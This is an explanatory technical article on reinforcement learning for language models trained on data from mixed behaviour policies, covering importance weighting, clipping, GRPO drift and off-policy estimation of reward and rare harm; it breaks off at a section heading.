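# Reinforcement learning on data from mixed behaviour policies: hidden biases, corrections and safety

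## How the source of a sample enters the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to make well-rewarded actions more likely. It learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Researchers developed the method on games, robots and control problems. In 2022 OpenAI used it at scale to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and it has since become a standard late stage in training large language models.

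Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply this vocabulary to language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The situation is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The policy is the language model. Appending a token to the text is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A rollout is one complete sampled answer or, in robotics, a robot's full sequence of actions.

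Reinforcement learning fine-tunes a language model, adjusting one that is already capable after learning from large amounts of text. In the basic loop that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes, the model samples answers to a batch of prompts, each answer receives a score, and an optimizer shifts the model's parameters towards the answers that scored well. The score usually covers the whole answer. It may come from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs tests on code, or from a reward model, a second model trained on human or AI judgements to score answers.

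In the textbook version of the policy gradient, the policy being trained (the current policy) produces every rollout. This is called on-policy training, and Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) remark in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that it rarely happens in practice. Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so developers reuse old ones or generate new ones on separate machines while the parameters are being updated. In *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of a training library, Li (2025) lists further sources: the same parameters running at a different numerical precision, stored rollouts from earlier versions of the policy, expert demonstrations and filtered data. The policy that produced a sample is its behaviour policy. Training is off-policy when it uses samples from any policy other than the current one.

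### Where the formula assumes a sampler

Write π(y) for the probability that the current policy gives to answer y, and r(y) for the reward. The expected reward J is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all possible answers. Training follows its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise J fastest. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), that gradient is

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).

Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, but π(y) is also how often the current policy samples y. So developers can average r(y) ∇log π(y) over a batch of the model's own rollouts and get the right gradient in expectation. This algorithm is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, and most methods in use today derive from it.

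The estimate is noisy, and the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from every reward. The difference r(y) − b is the advantage: how much better a sample did than, say, the average for the same prompt. The policy gradient in its common form is then the expected advantage times the gradient of the log-probability:

∇J = Σ π(y) [r(y) − b] ∇log π(y).

Lambert explains why subtracting a baseline b does not bias the policy gradient. The baseline contributes −b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) to the expected gradient, which equals −b Σ ∇π(y). This is 0 because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0.

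Both steps require the samples to come from π. If a different behaviour policy μ generates them, the batch average becomes Σ μ(y) [r(y) − b] ∇log π(y). Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that this is no longer the gradient of J. The baseline is no longer harmless either, because Σ μ(y) ∇log π(y) is generally not zero. This sum is the gradient for imitating μ, which developers also follow when they train a model to copy written examples.

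### The importance weight

The classical correction takes two lines. Start from the true gradient, then multiply and divide by μ(y):

∇J = Σ π(y) [r(y) − b] ∇log π(y)

= Σ μ(y) × [π(y)/μ(y)] × [r(y) − b] ∇log π(y).

The second line is an average over samples from μ, where each sample has an importance weight w(y) = π(y)/μ(y). The weight is above 1 for answers that the current policy is more likely to produce than the sampler was, and below 1 for answers it is less likely to produce. When several policies contribute data, μ can be their mixture, with each policy's probabilities weighted by its share of the samples.

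Dividing by μ(y) requires μ(y) to be nonzero for every answer y that the current policy might produce. This is called the support condition. If it fails, some of those answers never appear in the data, and reweighting cannot make up for their absence. Near-failures also cause problems, because an answer that the sampler produces once in a million rollouts, but the current policy produces far more often, gets a very large weight when it does appear.

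Importance weights become more extreme with language models, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In Li's example, the two policies differ by a factor of 1.1 at each token, so the weight is about 2.6 over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100. Many implementations therefore weight each token by its own ratio. This reduces the variance but is no longer exact, because a token's ratio doesn't include the probability of the preceding text. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the approximation is good only while the two policies stay close.

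Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples the data are worth. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Ten samples with equal weights have an effective sample size of ten, but if one weight is much larger than the other nine combined, the effective sample size is little more than one.

### Two answers with the same reward

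Suppose a model can answer a prompt in two ways. Answer A asks permission before a risky step, answer B takes the step without asking, and both earn reward 1. The current policy chooses A 50% of the time, and an old checkpoint (a saved earlier version of the model) chooses it 10% of the time. If half of the training samples come from each, A makes up 30% of the data.

The model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. With two answers, raising A's logit raises log π(A) at rate 1 − π(A) and lowers log π(B) at rate π(A). Both rates are 0.5 here. With on-policy samples and no baseline, the gradient on A's logit is

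0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0,

as it should be, since the expected reward is 1 whatever the model does. With the mixed data and no correction it is

0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.2.

Training now lowers the rate of asking, although asking earns no less reward. Weighting A by 0.5/0.3 and B by 0.5/0.7 changes the two terms to 0.25 and −0.25, so the gradient is 0 again.

If the current policy gives A probability p, the uncorrected gradient on the logit is 0.3 − p, so on a fixed dataset p falls until it reaches 30%. If half of each new batch comes from the current policy, A's share of the data falls along with p. That share is 0.5p + 0.05, which makes the gradient 0.5 × (0.1 − p), and the policy settles at the old checkpoint's 10%. When the reward favours neither action, uncorrected training therefore moves the policy towards the sampler's behaviour. An old checkpoint that asked 90% of the time would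 instead give an initial gradient of +0.2 and teach the model to ask more.

When every reward is 1, a baseline b multiplies the error by 1 − b. A baseline of 1 removes the error without importance weights, because every advantage is then zero. A baseline of 0.5 reduces it to −0.1, while a baseline of 2 changes it to +0.2 and pushes the policy away from the sampler. Le Roux and colleagues prove more generally that, without importance weights, a positive baseline adds a push away from the sampling distribution and a negative baseline adds a pull towards it. When every reward is 1, their formula reduces to 1 − b times a measure of the distance between the sampler and the policy.

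The pull toward the data is sometimes useful. Cao and colleagues deliberately lower the baseline in an update that also penalizes departures from a reference model. The lower baseline adds imitation, which keeps the policy near the data, and they prove that the result does about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. This guarantee applies only to reward, so for a habit that the reward does not measure, staying near the data can be good or bad depending on what the data contain.

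### Truncation, clipping and masking

Full importance weights are exact in expectation but often too noisy to use, so practitioners limit them. Leaving them out is also dangerous when some answers have a negative advantage. On-policy training stops lowering an answer's probability once the answer is too improbable to be sampled, but a fixed dataset keeps supplying that answer, so training keeps lowering its probability without limit. Le Roux and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way on school arithmetic problems, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, no importance weights and no baseline. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs contained no final answer that a program could read.

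Truncation replaces any weight w above a threshold C with C. Le Roux and colleagues set C to 1, and Li gives 2 as a typical value.

Clipping stops the update once the weight leaves a range. It comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced so that developers could take several steps on the same batch. PPO maximizes the average of

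min( w × adv, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × adv ),

where adv is the advantage, the clip function forces w into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. Because of the minimum, the gradient vanishes in just two cases: a good sample whose probability is already more than ε above the sampler's in relative terms, and a bad sample whose probability is already more than ε below it. Everywhere else the ordinary weighted update goes ahead. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

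Masking drops a sample or token from the batch when its weight falls outside set bounds. Li recommends it over truncation when the samples with large weights are likely to be garbage.

The table applies all three to the two answers, with the 30/70 mixture as the behaviour policy, no baseline, and a hypothetical batch of ten samples, three of A and seven of B.

| Correction | Weight on A | Weight on B | Gradient on A's logit (true value 0) | Effective sample size |
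|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | 10 |
| Full importance weights | 1.67 | 0.71 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Truncation at 1 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.10 | 9.7 |
| PPO clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.25 | 7 |
| Masking above 1.5 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.25 | 7 |

Truncation removes half of the error. Clipping and masking make it worse than no correction at all. The current policy favours A more than the data do, so A is the answer with the large weight, and the large weights are what these methods cut. PPO's authors had in mind a ratio that starts at 1 for every batch and drifts as training proceeds. Here it starts at 1.67, and the clip switches A off before the first step. (If the code instead compares each sample with the particular checkpoint that wrote it, clipping leaves −0.125, which is better but still not 0.)

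The exact size of these errors depends on the thresholds, and a cap of 2 would have left both weights unchanged, but the direction of the errors is general. A large weight means only that the current policy assigns a sample a much higher probability than its sampler did, which is true of some garbage and equally of good habits the model picked up recently. Effective sample size does not reveal these errors either. Truncation raises it from 8.4 to 9.7 while making the gradient worse, and a value of 7 looks healthy even though the batch no longer contains any requests for permission.

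### GRPO and the group average

PPO normally gets its baseline from a second neural network that predicts the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, replaced that network with a calculation that takes much less compute. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt (64 in the paper's training run), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets the resulting number as its advantage. GRPO then uses PPO's clipped objective plus a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

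Subtracting the average reward removes the bias when A and B are the only answers. All rewards are 1, so the average is 1 and the reward part of the update is zero, whichever policy produced the samples. This depends on the rewards being equal. Suppose we add a third answer, C, that fails and earns 0. The current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, while the mixed data contains them in proportions of 15%, 35% and 50%. The average reward is now 0.5. If we leave out the division by the standard deviation, the true gradient raises the logits of A and B by 0.125 each. The uncorrected gradient raises A's by 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 and B's by 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. The model correctly learns to avoid failure, but it also learns to ask in a smaller share of its successful answers.

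The sampler can cause training to converge on an action that doesn't have the highest reward. Yao and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1, and a sampler that chooses them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. With the average reward of 0.58 as the baseline and no importance weights, the push towards the second action is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132, while the push towards the best action is 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042. Training converges on the second action because the sampler chose it six times as often as the best one.

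The algebra is better established than its importance in real training. Yao and colleagues also ran GRPO-style training on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and rollouts from outdated checkpoints, with and without importance weights. The results were nearly identical as long as clipping stayed on, and unclipped REINFORCE collapsed. They conclude that the results depend mostly on clipping and that the weights are dispensable. This is decent evidence about reward in that setting, but it cannot settle whether the weights matter for a habit like asking permission. In the two-answer example, the reward stays at 1 however rare the habit becomes, so detecting a change would require counting the requests.

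### Three kinds of safety property

For these comparisons, a safety property is a testable statement about the policy that takes one of three forms.

A safety claim may be that a harmful act stays below a set rate, for example that a coding agent deletes files outside its own project in fewer than one session in 10,000. Because the act is so rare, a batch can have a high effective sample size overall and still contain no example of it.

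A safe habit, such as asking permission in answer A, may persist even though the reward does not measure it. Because the reward neither encourages nor discourages such a habit, even a small sampling error can determine what happens to it over a long run.

The property may also be that the policy gains nothing by avoiding human overrides. For a delivery robot whose supervisor can take over the controls, this property holds if the robot's expected reward is no higher on a route where the supervisor cannot intervene than on an otherwise equal route where the supervisor can. The human is one of the behaviour policies in this case, so whether the property holds depends on how the training rule credits the rewards that follow the human's actions.

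## Estimating reward and rare harm from several policies' logs

Developers often want to estimate a new policy's average reward or rate of harmful acts before they let it run. If they have logs of older policies' actions and rewards, they can do this by reweighting the logs, which is called off-policy evaluation. It uses the same importance weights as the policy gradient, but it is an easier problem because the answer is a single number and the policy stays fixed during estimation.

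In the simplest case, each sample is one decision. For example, a website picks an advertisement and records whether the visitor clicked. The developers know every logging policy (or logger), and the log includes the probability the logger gave to the action it chose.

### Three ways to weight the samples

*Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) compares three estimators for this case. Let π be the new policy, and let loggers μ₁ to μ_K contribute n₁ to n_K samples, n in total.

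Own-logger weighting multiplies each reward by its importance weight π(a)/μᵢ(a), where μᵢ is the logger that chose action a, and averages over all n samples. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated draws of the data, because the logger's probability cancels as it does in the policy gradient. For this to hold, every logger must have a nonzero probability of choosing each rewarded action that π might choose.

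Balanced weighting instead divides by the action's average probability across the loggers, μ_avg(a) = Σ (nᵢ/n) μᵢ(a). The estimate from one logger's samples alone is then biased, but the biases cancel across loggers because the pooled data contain action a at the rate μ_avg(a). Only μ_avg has to satisfy the support condition, so one logger can omit an action as long as another takes it.

Inverse-variance weighting makes a separate own-logger estimate from each logger's samples, then averages these estimates, giving less weight to the noisier ones. Each estimate is unbiased, so any average with fixed weights that sum to 1 is also unbiased. Like own-logger weighting, the method needs support from every logger.

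The three methods can differ greatly in variance. Suppose there is one situation and two actions, with rewards 1 and 0. The new policy picks the rewarded action 90% of the time, so its true value is 0.9. Logger A also picks it 90% of the time, while logger B picks it 10% of the time. The log holds one draw from each logger.

| Method | Weight on a rewarded draw from A | Weight on a rewarded draw from B | Variance of the estimate |
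|---|---|---|---|
| Own-logger | 1 | 9 | 1.845 |
| Balanced | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.146 |
| A's draw alone | 1 | not used | 0.09 |
| Inverse-variance | 1, with A's estimate counting 98.8% | 9, with B's estimate counting 1.2% | 0.089 |

Under own-logger weighting, A's draw contributes 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. B's draw contributes 9 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 81 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.29. The average of the two draws has variance (0.09 + 7.29)/4 = 1.845, about 20 times that of A's draw alone, so developers using this method would get a lower-variance estimate by discarding B's data.

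The average logger picks the rewarded action half the time, so balanced weighting gives both draws a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each draw then has variance 1.8² × 0.09 = 0.2916, and their average has half that variance, 0.146. This is a large improvement, but the estimate is still worse than it would be without B's data. Only inverse-variance weighting improves the estimate by including B's data, and it does so only slightly.

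Agarwal and colleagues prove that balanced and inverse-variance weighting never have more variance than own-logger weighting, but neither always beats the other. In their experiments, which turned three labelled datasets into logged decisions, inverse-variance weighting did better when the two loggers were very different, and balanced weighting did better when they were similar. Dropping the worse logger's data improved own-logger weighting in many of the settings, so the effect also occurs outside toy examples.

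Inverse-variance weighting can fail in practice because developers don't know the variances and have to estimate them from the same log. If B supplies ten draws, there is a 35% chance that none earns a reward. B's estimate is then 0 with a measured variance of 0, so the formula gives B nearly all of the weight even though its data are the worst available.

### The minimum-variance estimator

Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, found an estimator that is at least as good as all three. It adds a prediction q(a) of each action's reward to balanced weighting. For each sample, with action a and reward r, it computes

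[π(a)/μ_avg(a)] × [r − q(a)] + Σ π(a′) q(a′),

and then averages over the samples. The sum on the right is the predicted reward of the new policy, and the weighted term corrects it by the prediction errors in the log. If q is the true expected reward, the variance of the estimate is V*/n, where

V* = E[(π/μ_avg)² σ²] + Var(v).

Here σ² is the variance of the reward for a given action, the expectation is over the pooled data, and v is the new policy's expected reward in each situation. Kallus and colleagues prove that no estimator in a broad class has a variance below this bound. The bound is the same whether or not the estimator uses the labels that identify each sample's logger.

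In the two-action example, V* is 0 because each action has a fixed reward and there is only one situation. The estimate is 0.9 whichever actions the loggers drew. However, this requires the true q, and anyone who knew the reward of both actions would not need the logs. In practice, developers fit q to part of the data and evaluate on the rest, so they approach the bound only with large samples.

Huh and Seo (2026) obtain part of this benefit without a reward model in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*. They add a correction term built from the loggers' probabilities. The term averages zero, so it introduces no bias, and they choose its coefficients to cancel as much noise as possible. In the two-action example, it could cancel all the noise. In a synthetic test with a million samples, their estimator had a relative error of 0.020%, compared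 with 0.054% for inverse-variance weighting.

Kallus and colleagues tested the estimators on two datasets of handwritten digits. One logger followed the target classifier 95% of the time and otherwise chose at random, and the other followed it only 5% of the time. The ranking of the older estimators changed with the dataset and the mix of loggers, while the new ones did better overall. The logger labels still helped in fitting q. A version that accounted for the fixed numbers of samples from each logger had up to 45% less error than one that ignored those numbers.

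These differences carry over to training. In *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers*, He, Xia and colleagues (2019) trained policies to label items, using equal amounts of data from a nearly random logger and a competent one. On their Yeast dataset, own-logger weighting led to 4.00 wrong labels per item and inverse-variance weighting to 3.76. When they also constrained the policy to stay close to the loggers, adding data from the nearly random logger made the own-logger version worse and the inverse-variance version better. But on two of the three datasets, every trained policy did worse than the competent logger, so good weighting did not guarantee that learning from the mixture was worthwhile.

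### A harmful act that the logs barely contain

These results all concern the average reward. Suppose the logging policies commit a harmful act with probability 0.001 and the new policy would commit it with probability 0.05. To estimate the harm rate, developers can score each sample 1 if it contains the act and 0 otherwise. The correct weight on a harmful sample is 0.05/0.001 = 50.

If developers cap weights at 2, the expected estimate is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, which is 25 times too low. If they mask samples with large weights, as some do when training large language models, the estimate is exactly 0. Harmful samples have large weights because the new policy is much more likely to cause the harm, so both methods remove evidence of it.

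Full weights are right on average, but an estimate from only 1,000 samples can be far off. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the log contains no harmful act, in which case every weighting method gives an estimate of 0. With full weights, one harmful act, which is about equally likely, gives the correct 5%, and two give 10%. The standard deviation of the estimate is 5 percentage points, as large as the rate itself, and reducing it to half a point would take about 100,000 samples. A better estimator can't make up for the missing data. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) uses the probability that a given set of actions never appears in the log to derive a lower limit on the error of any estimator.

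If a log of 1,000 samples contains no incidents, the logging policies' harm rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Multiplying by 50 gives an upper bound of 15% for the new policy, which is far too high to be reassuring.

The effective sample size is highest when the log contains no information about the harm. If none of the 1,000 samples is a harmful act, they all have the same weight, 0.95/0.999, and the effective sample size is 1,000. A single harmful act, with its weight of 50, reduces it to 294.

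Data from a policy that commits the harmful act more often, in a setting where the act does no damage, helps most. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 samples come from a sandboxed policy that commits the act 10% of the time. The average logger's rate is then 5.05%, and the balanced weight on a harmful sample falls from 50 to about 1. The estimate's standard deviation falls from 5 percentage points to 0.7. Own-logger weighting would leave it at 3.5 percentage points, because a rare harmful sample from the careful logger would still have a weight of 50.

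Inverse-variance weighting could badly underestimate harm on the same data. The careful logger's 500 samples have a 61% chance of containing no harmful act. If they contain none, their measured variance is 0, so the formula would give the logger's estimate of zero harm nearly all the weight and the roughly 50 harmful acts from the sandbox would barely affect the result.

Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, study how to choose such data when some loggers cost more than others. Their algorithm repeatedly buys a sample from the logger that most reduces the estimated variance per unit of cost, and they prove that it converges to the best mix. It estimates variance from the samples it has already bought, so a harm missing from those samples would do little to direct further sampling. Douglas, Persson and Provost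 (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe a related trade-off. A logger that concentrates on high-reward actions reduces variance, but its data may lack actions that a future policy would take.

### Guarantees for a new policy

An estimate without an error margin is a poor basis for deploying a policy. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a method for computing a lower bound on a policy's expected reward at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. The method can use whole sequences of actions logged by several policies, and it multiplies each sequence's reward by its importance weight.

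A few of these products could be enormous. In the paper's test, a simulated car had to get up a hill, and each sequence had 20 steps. The largest possible weighted reward was more than a billion, but the largest among 100,000 sequences was 316 and the average was 0.191. Standard inequalities depend on the largest possible value, so one of them gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is useless for a reward that lies between 0 and 1.

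Thomas and colleagues cap the weighted rewards. Capping can only lower their average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They use a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound, which was 0.154 in the car test. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) later introduced a bound for single decisions that uses weights divided by their sum, and reported tighter intervals than those of its main competitors.

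Capping the weights is dangerous when estimating harm because it lowers the estimated rate. Developers can fix this by giving each safe sample a score of 1 and each harmful sample 0, so that a lower bound on the average score gives an upper bound on harm. In the rare-harm example, a safe sample has a weight of 0.951. If all 1,000 samples are safe, the estimated harm rate is still 4.9%, because the new policy puts about that much probability on acts missing from the log. With a cap of 1, the inequality of Thomas and colleagues gives an upper bound of 5.8% at 95% confidence, close to the true rate of 5%.

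This approach treats any behaviour missing from the logs as harmful, which is the right default for safety but will make many harmless policies fail. It also works unusually well in the example because all safe samples there have equal weights. These weights vary widely when answers are hundreds of tokens long, and the ceiling could easily be too high to be useful.

Developers usually want to find a better policy as well as evaluate one. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh call a learning algorithm safe if it has at most a probability δ of returning a policy whose expected reward is below a chosen floor. Their algorithm uses a fifth of the data to pick one candidate and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on its expected reward. If that bound is below the floor, the algorithm returns no policy. It must test only one candidate because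 testing two on the same data could raise the chance of wrongly passing at least one to as much as 2δ, and a realistic search considers far more than two.

The guarantee requires exact logging probabilities, independent sequences, and an environment that stays the same between logging and deployment. The loggers needn't cover everything the new policy might do, since missing actions only lower the bound. Thomas and colleagues also offer what they call "semi-safe" versions, based on a t-test and on resampling the data, which need less data but can exceed the stated error rate. In every version, safety means a minimum reward, so a policy can pass the test and still commit harmful acts that don't reduce the reward.

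*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents an algorithm that copies the logging policy wherever data are scarce and changes its behaviour only where there are enough samples. It guarantees that the new policy performs at least as well as the logger, up to a margin of error. Copying would keep the probability of the rare harmful act near the logger's 0.001 instead of letting it rise to 0.05. It would also preserve any rare harmful actions the logger already takes and stop rare good ones from becoming common.

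### Learning under a cost limit

Harm can also be measured separately from reward, as a cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the standard formulation, which maximizes expected reward while keeping expected total cost at or below κ and limiting how far the policy departs from the one that produced the data. Because the cost limit applies to the average over runs, it permits an occasional very bad run if most runs are harmless.

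The usual solution penalizes cost and increases the penalty weight whenever the estimated cost exceeds κ. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the data cover too little, the cost estimate is biased, so the weight is wrong and the policy becomes either unsafe or too cautious. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) replaces the weight with a cost budget that it updates at every step, and it rules out actions that would exceed the remaining budget.

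Deleting the unsafe runs and learning only from safe ones can still produce an unsafe policy. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A recording may show a robot moving fast towards an obstacle and end just before a collision because someone stopped the robot. Nothing in that run is unsafe by itself, so it gives an algorithm no signal to avoid this behaviour.

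Their method, PROCO, uses knowledge from outside the log. A large language model is given a description of the safety rule and writes a program that labels states as unsafe, including states merely close to a violation. PROCO also learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, and uses these predictions to simulate runs that end in violations. The policy then learns to avoid the states that lead to violations. PROCO has at most 100 samples of recorded violations, which it uses to check the labelling program.

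The researchers removed all unsafe data from 17 simulated robot tasks. FISOR, an existing method for learning safe policies from logs, met the safety threshold on none of the tasks alone and on 15 with PROCO. Average normalized reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so much of the safety came from doing less of the task. The results are good evidence that outside knowledge can make up for missing examples of harm, but not that the resulting policy meets a strict limit, because the threshold allowed some violations. Even if the labelling program catches all 100 recorded violations, it could still miss about 3% of violations of the same kind. That share could be higher, because the language model revises the program after seeing its results on those samples.

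### When a source's probabilities are missing

Some sources, such as human operators or models whose developers kept only the text, have no recorded probabilities. Developers can try to estimate the probabilities from the data, but some of the guarantees depend on exact values.

Estimating the loggers' probabilities from the data biases the harm estimate. Suppose the developers have to estimate the loggers' 0.001 probability of the harmful act from the same 1,000 samples. If the act appears k times, they estimate its probability as k/1,000, and the weighted harm rate is exactly 5% for any k above 0. If the act never appears, the estimated harm rate is 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.63 × 5% = 3.2%, which is too low, although the estimate is exactly right 63% of the time, compared with 37% when using the recorded probability. This method works only because the same situation recurs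 1,000 times. Long answers almost never repeat, so developers would need a model of the logger, and such a model is least reliable for rare acts.

Kallus and colleagues prove that, with large samples, the minimum possible variance is the same whether or not the logging policies are known. Their estimator reaches this minimum if the errors in the predicted rewards and the estimated probabilities shrink fast enough. It also converges to the right answer even if only one of the two models, for rewards or for probabilities, is correct. But if the log contains no harmful acts, both models may be wrong about them. Huh and Seo's estimator also converges if the estimated probabilities do, but errors in those probabilities generally change its margin of error.

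The high-confidence bounds are no longer guaranteed to hold, because a weight that is too large can push the lower bound above the true value. In the safe-outcome calculation, the estimated harm of 4.9% came entirely from the difference between 0.95 and 0.999. If the developers had mistakenly taken the loggers' probability of a safe act to be 0.95, every safe sample would have had a weight of 1 and the estimated harm would have been zero.

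Baseline copying suffers much less when the behaviour policy has to be estimated. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves guarantees relative to the true behaviour policy even when the algorithm has only an estimate of it, and reports little loss of performance in experiments. The methods for learning under a cost limit also lose little, since they already assume that the behaviour policy is unknown. Their weak point is the cost estimate. The theorems behind PROCO, for instance, assume that its predictions of the environment are accurate or have bounded error.

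## A stale sampler and a quantized sampler compared

The new policy stays fixed in off-policy evaluation, but in training it changes after every batch, and the gap between it and the policy that generated the data can change too. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained small language models with two kinds of flawed sampler, one that computed with low numerical precision and one that used old parameters. A correction that worked for one sampler could fail for the other.

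### Why two copies of one model disagree

Developers usually run two programs during reinforcement learning. An inference engine, built for speed, generates the answers, and a training program computes gradients on them. Below, the sampler is the model as the inference engine runs it (the behaviour policy), and the trainer is the model as the training program runs it (the current policy).

The two programs can give the same token different probabilities even when their parameters are identical. Computers round their results, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions, and the two programs calculate in different orders (*Beyond Precision*, 2026). *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example from a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. Quantization, which stores and computes numbers with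 fewer bits to save time and memory, increases the difference between the programs' probabilities. Researchers call this difference the training-inference mismatch.

Sampling with old parameters also creates a gap between the sampler and the trainer. A trainer that waits for every answer sits idle until the longest one finishes, and some coding sessions take hours. Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by letting the sampler continue with earlier parameters. In one tool-use task, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, matched the accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105. Li and colleagues use "mismatch" for the gap from both sources. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use the word only for disagreement at identical parameters. They note that this disagreement is hard to inspect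 because off-policy drift is mixed in with it.

Li and colleagues separate the two with one extra calculation. Let μ be the sampler's probability for a token, π the trainer's, and π_old the probability that the training program gives when it runs with the sampler's parameters. Then

log π − log μ = (log π − log π_old) + (log π_old − log μ).

For every sampled token, the total gap log π − log μ is exactly the sum of the policy lag, log π − log π_old, and the numerical discrepancy, log π_old − log μ. The lag comes only from differences in the parameters, and the discrepancy comes only from differences in the programs. If μ is 0.20, π_old is 0.21 and π is 0.30, the total gap is 0.41 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), of which 0.36 is lag and 0.05 is discrepancy.

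With an 8-bit sampler, the discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout training, or about a 2% difference in probability. This discrepancy comes from the engine and hardly changes as the trainer learns. The lag with a stale sampler grew roughly a hundredfold in 40 steps, because the trainer's own updates produce it.

### The drift term

Consider one prefix, meaning the prompt plus the text written so far. Each possible next token has a score s, the gradient of its log-probability under the trainer, and an expected advantage a. Since the sampler picks the token, the expected update at this prefix is the average of a × s over the sampler's choices. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

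E_μ[a s] = E_μ[a] × E_μ[s] + Cov_μ(a, s).

The covariance measures which tokens lead to better results, and the trainer should learn from it. Marek and Ryabinin call the product E_μ[a] × E_μ[s] the drift. It depends on the advantages only through their average, so it is the same size whether or not the choice of token matters. In on-policy training the average score is zero, so there is no drift. In off-policy training the drift generally points towards imitating the sampler, as it does for whole answers.

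Suppose the model can ask permission at this prefix or act without asking, and the choice does not affect the reward. The trainer asks 50% of the time and the sampler 40%. The average score on the logit for asking is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1. If answers that reach this prefix beat the group average by 0.5 on average, the drift is −0.05, and the trainer learns to ask less, moving toward the sampler. If they fall short by the same amount, the drift is +0.05 and the trainer moves away from the sampler.

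When the outlook is good, almost anything the sampler writes gets a positive advantage, so training makes the sampler's usual choices more likely, and when the outlook is bad, training makes them less likely. In this example, asking has no effect on the reward, so the covariance is zero and drift is the entire expected update from this prefix. The same is true for any safe habit that the reward does not measure.

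GRPO's group average does not remove the drift. It makes the advantages sum to zero over all the answers to a prompt, which was enough in the earlier example with two equally rewarded answers. But partway through an answer, the expected advantage is positive after correct working and negative after a mistake, so drift remains at exactly the prefixes the policy is trained on.

Drift also accumulates because the trainer imitates a distorted copy of itself, whereas a model that imitates a fixed teacher stops changing once it matches the teacher. Suppose quantization always lowers the rate of asking by 10 percentage points and the outlook is good. The trainer moves from 50% towards 40%, but once the sampler receives the new parameters, it asks only 30% of the time, so the trainer can never match it. Marek and Ryabinin tested this with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, adding a small error to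 the sampler's parameters. Training was stable on a fixed set of samples, but when the sampler kept receiving the trainer's parameters, training was less stable than with either of the other two reward schemes they tried.

### Weighting tokens or whole answers

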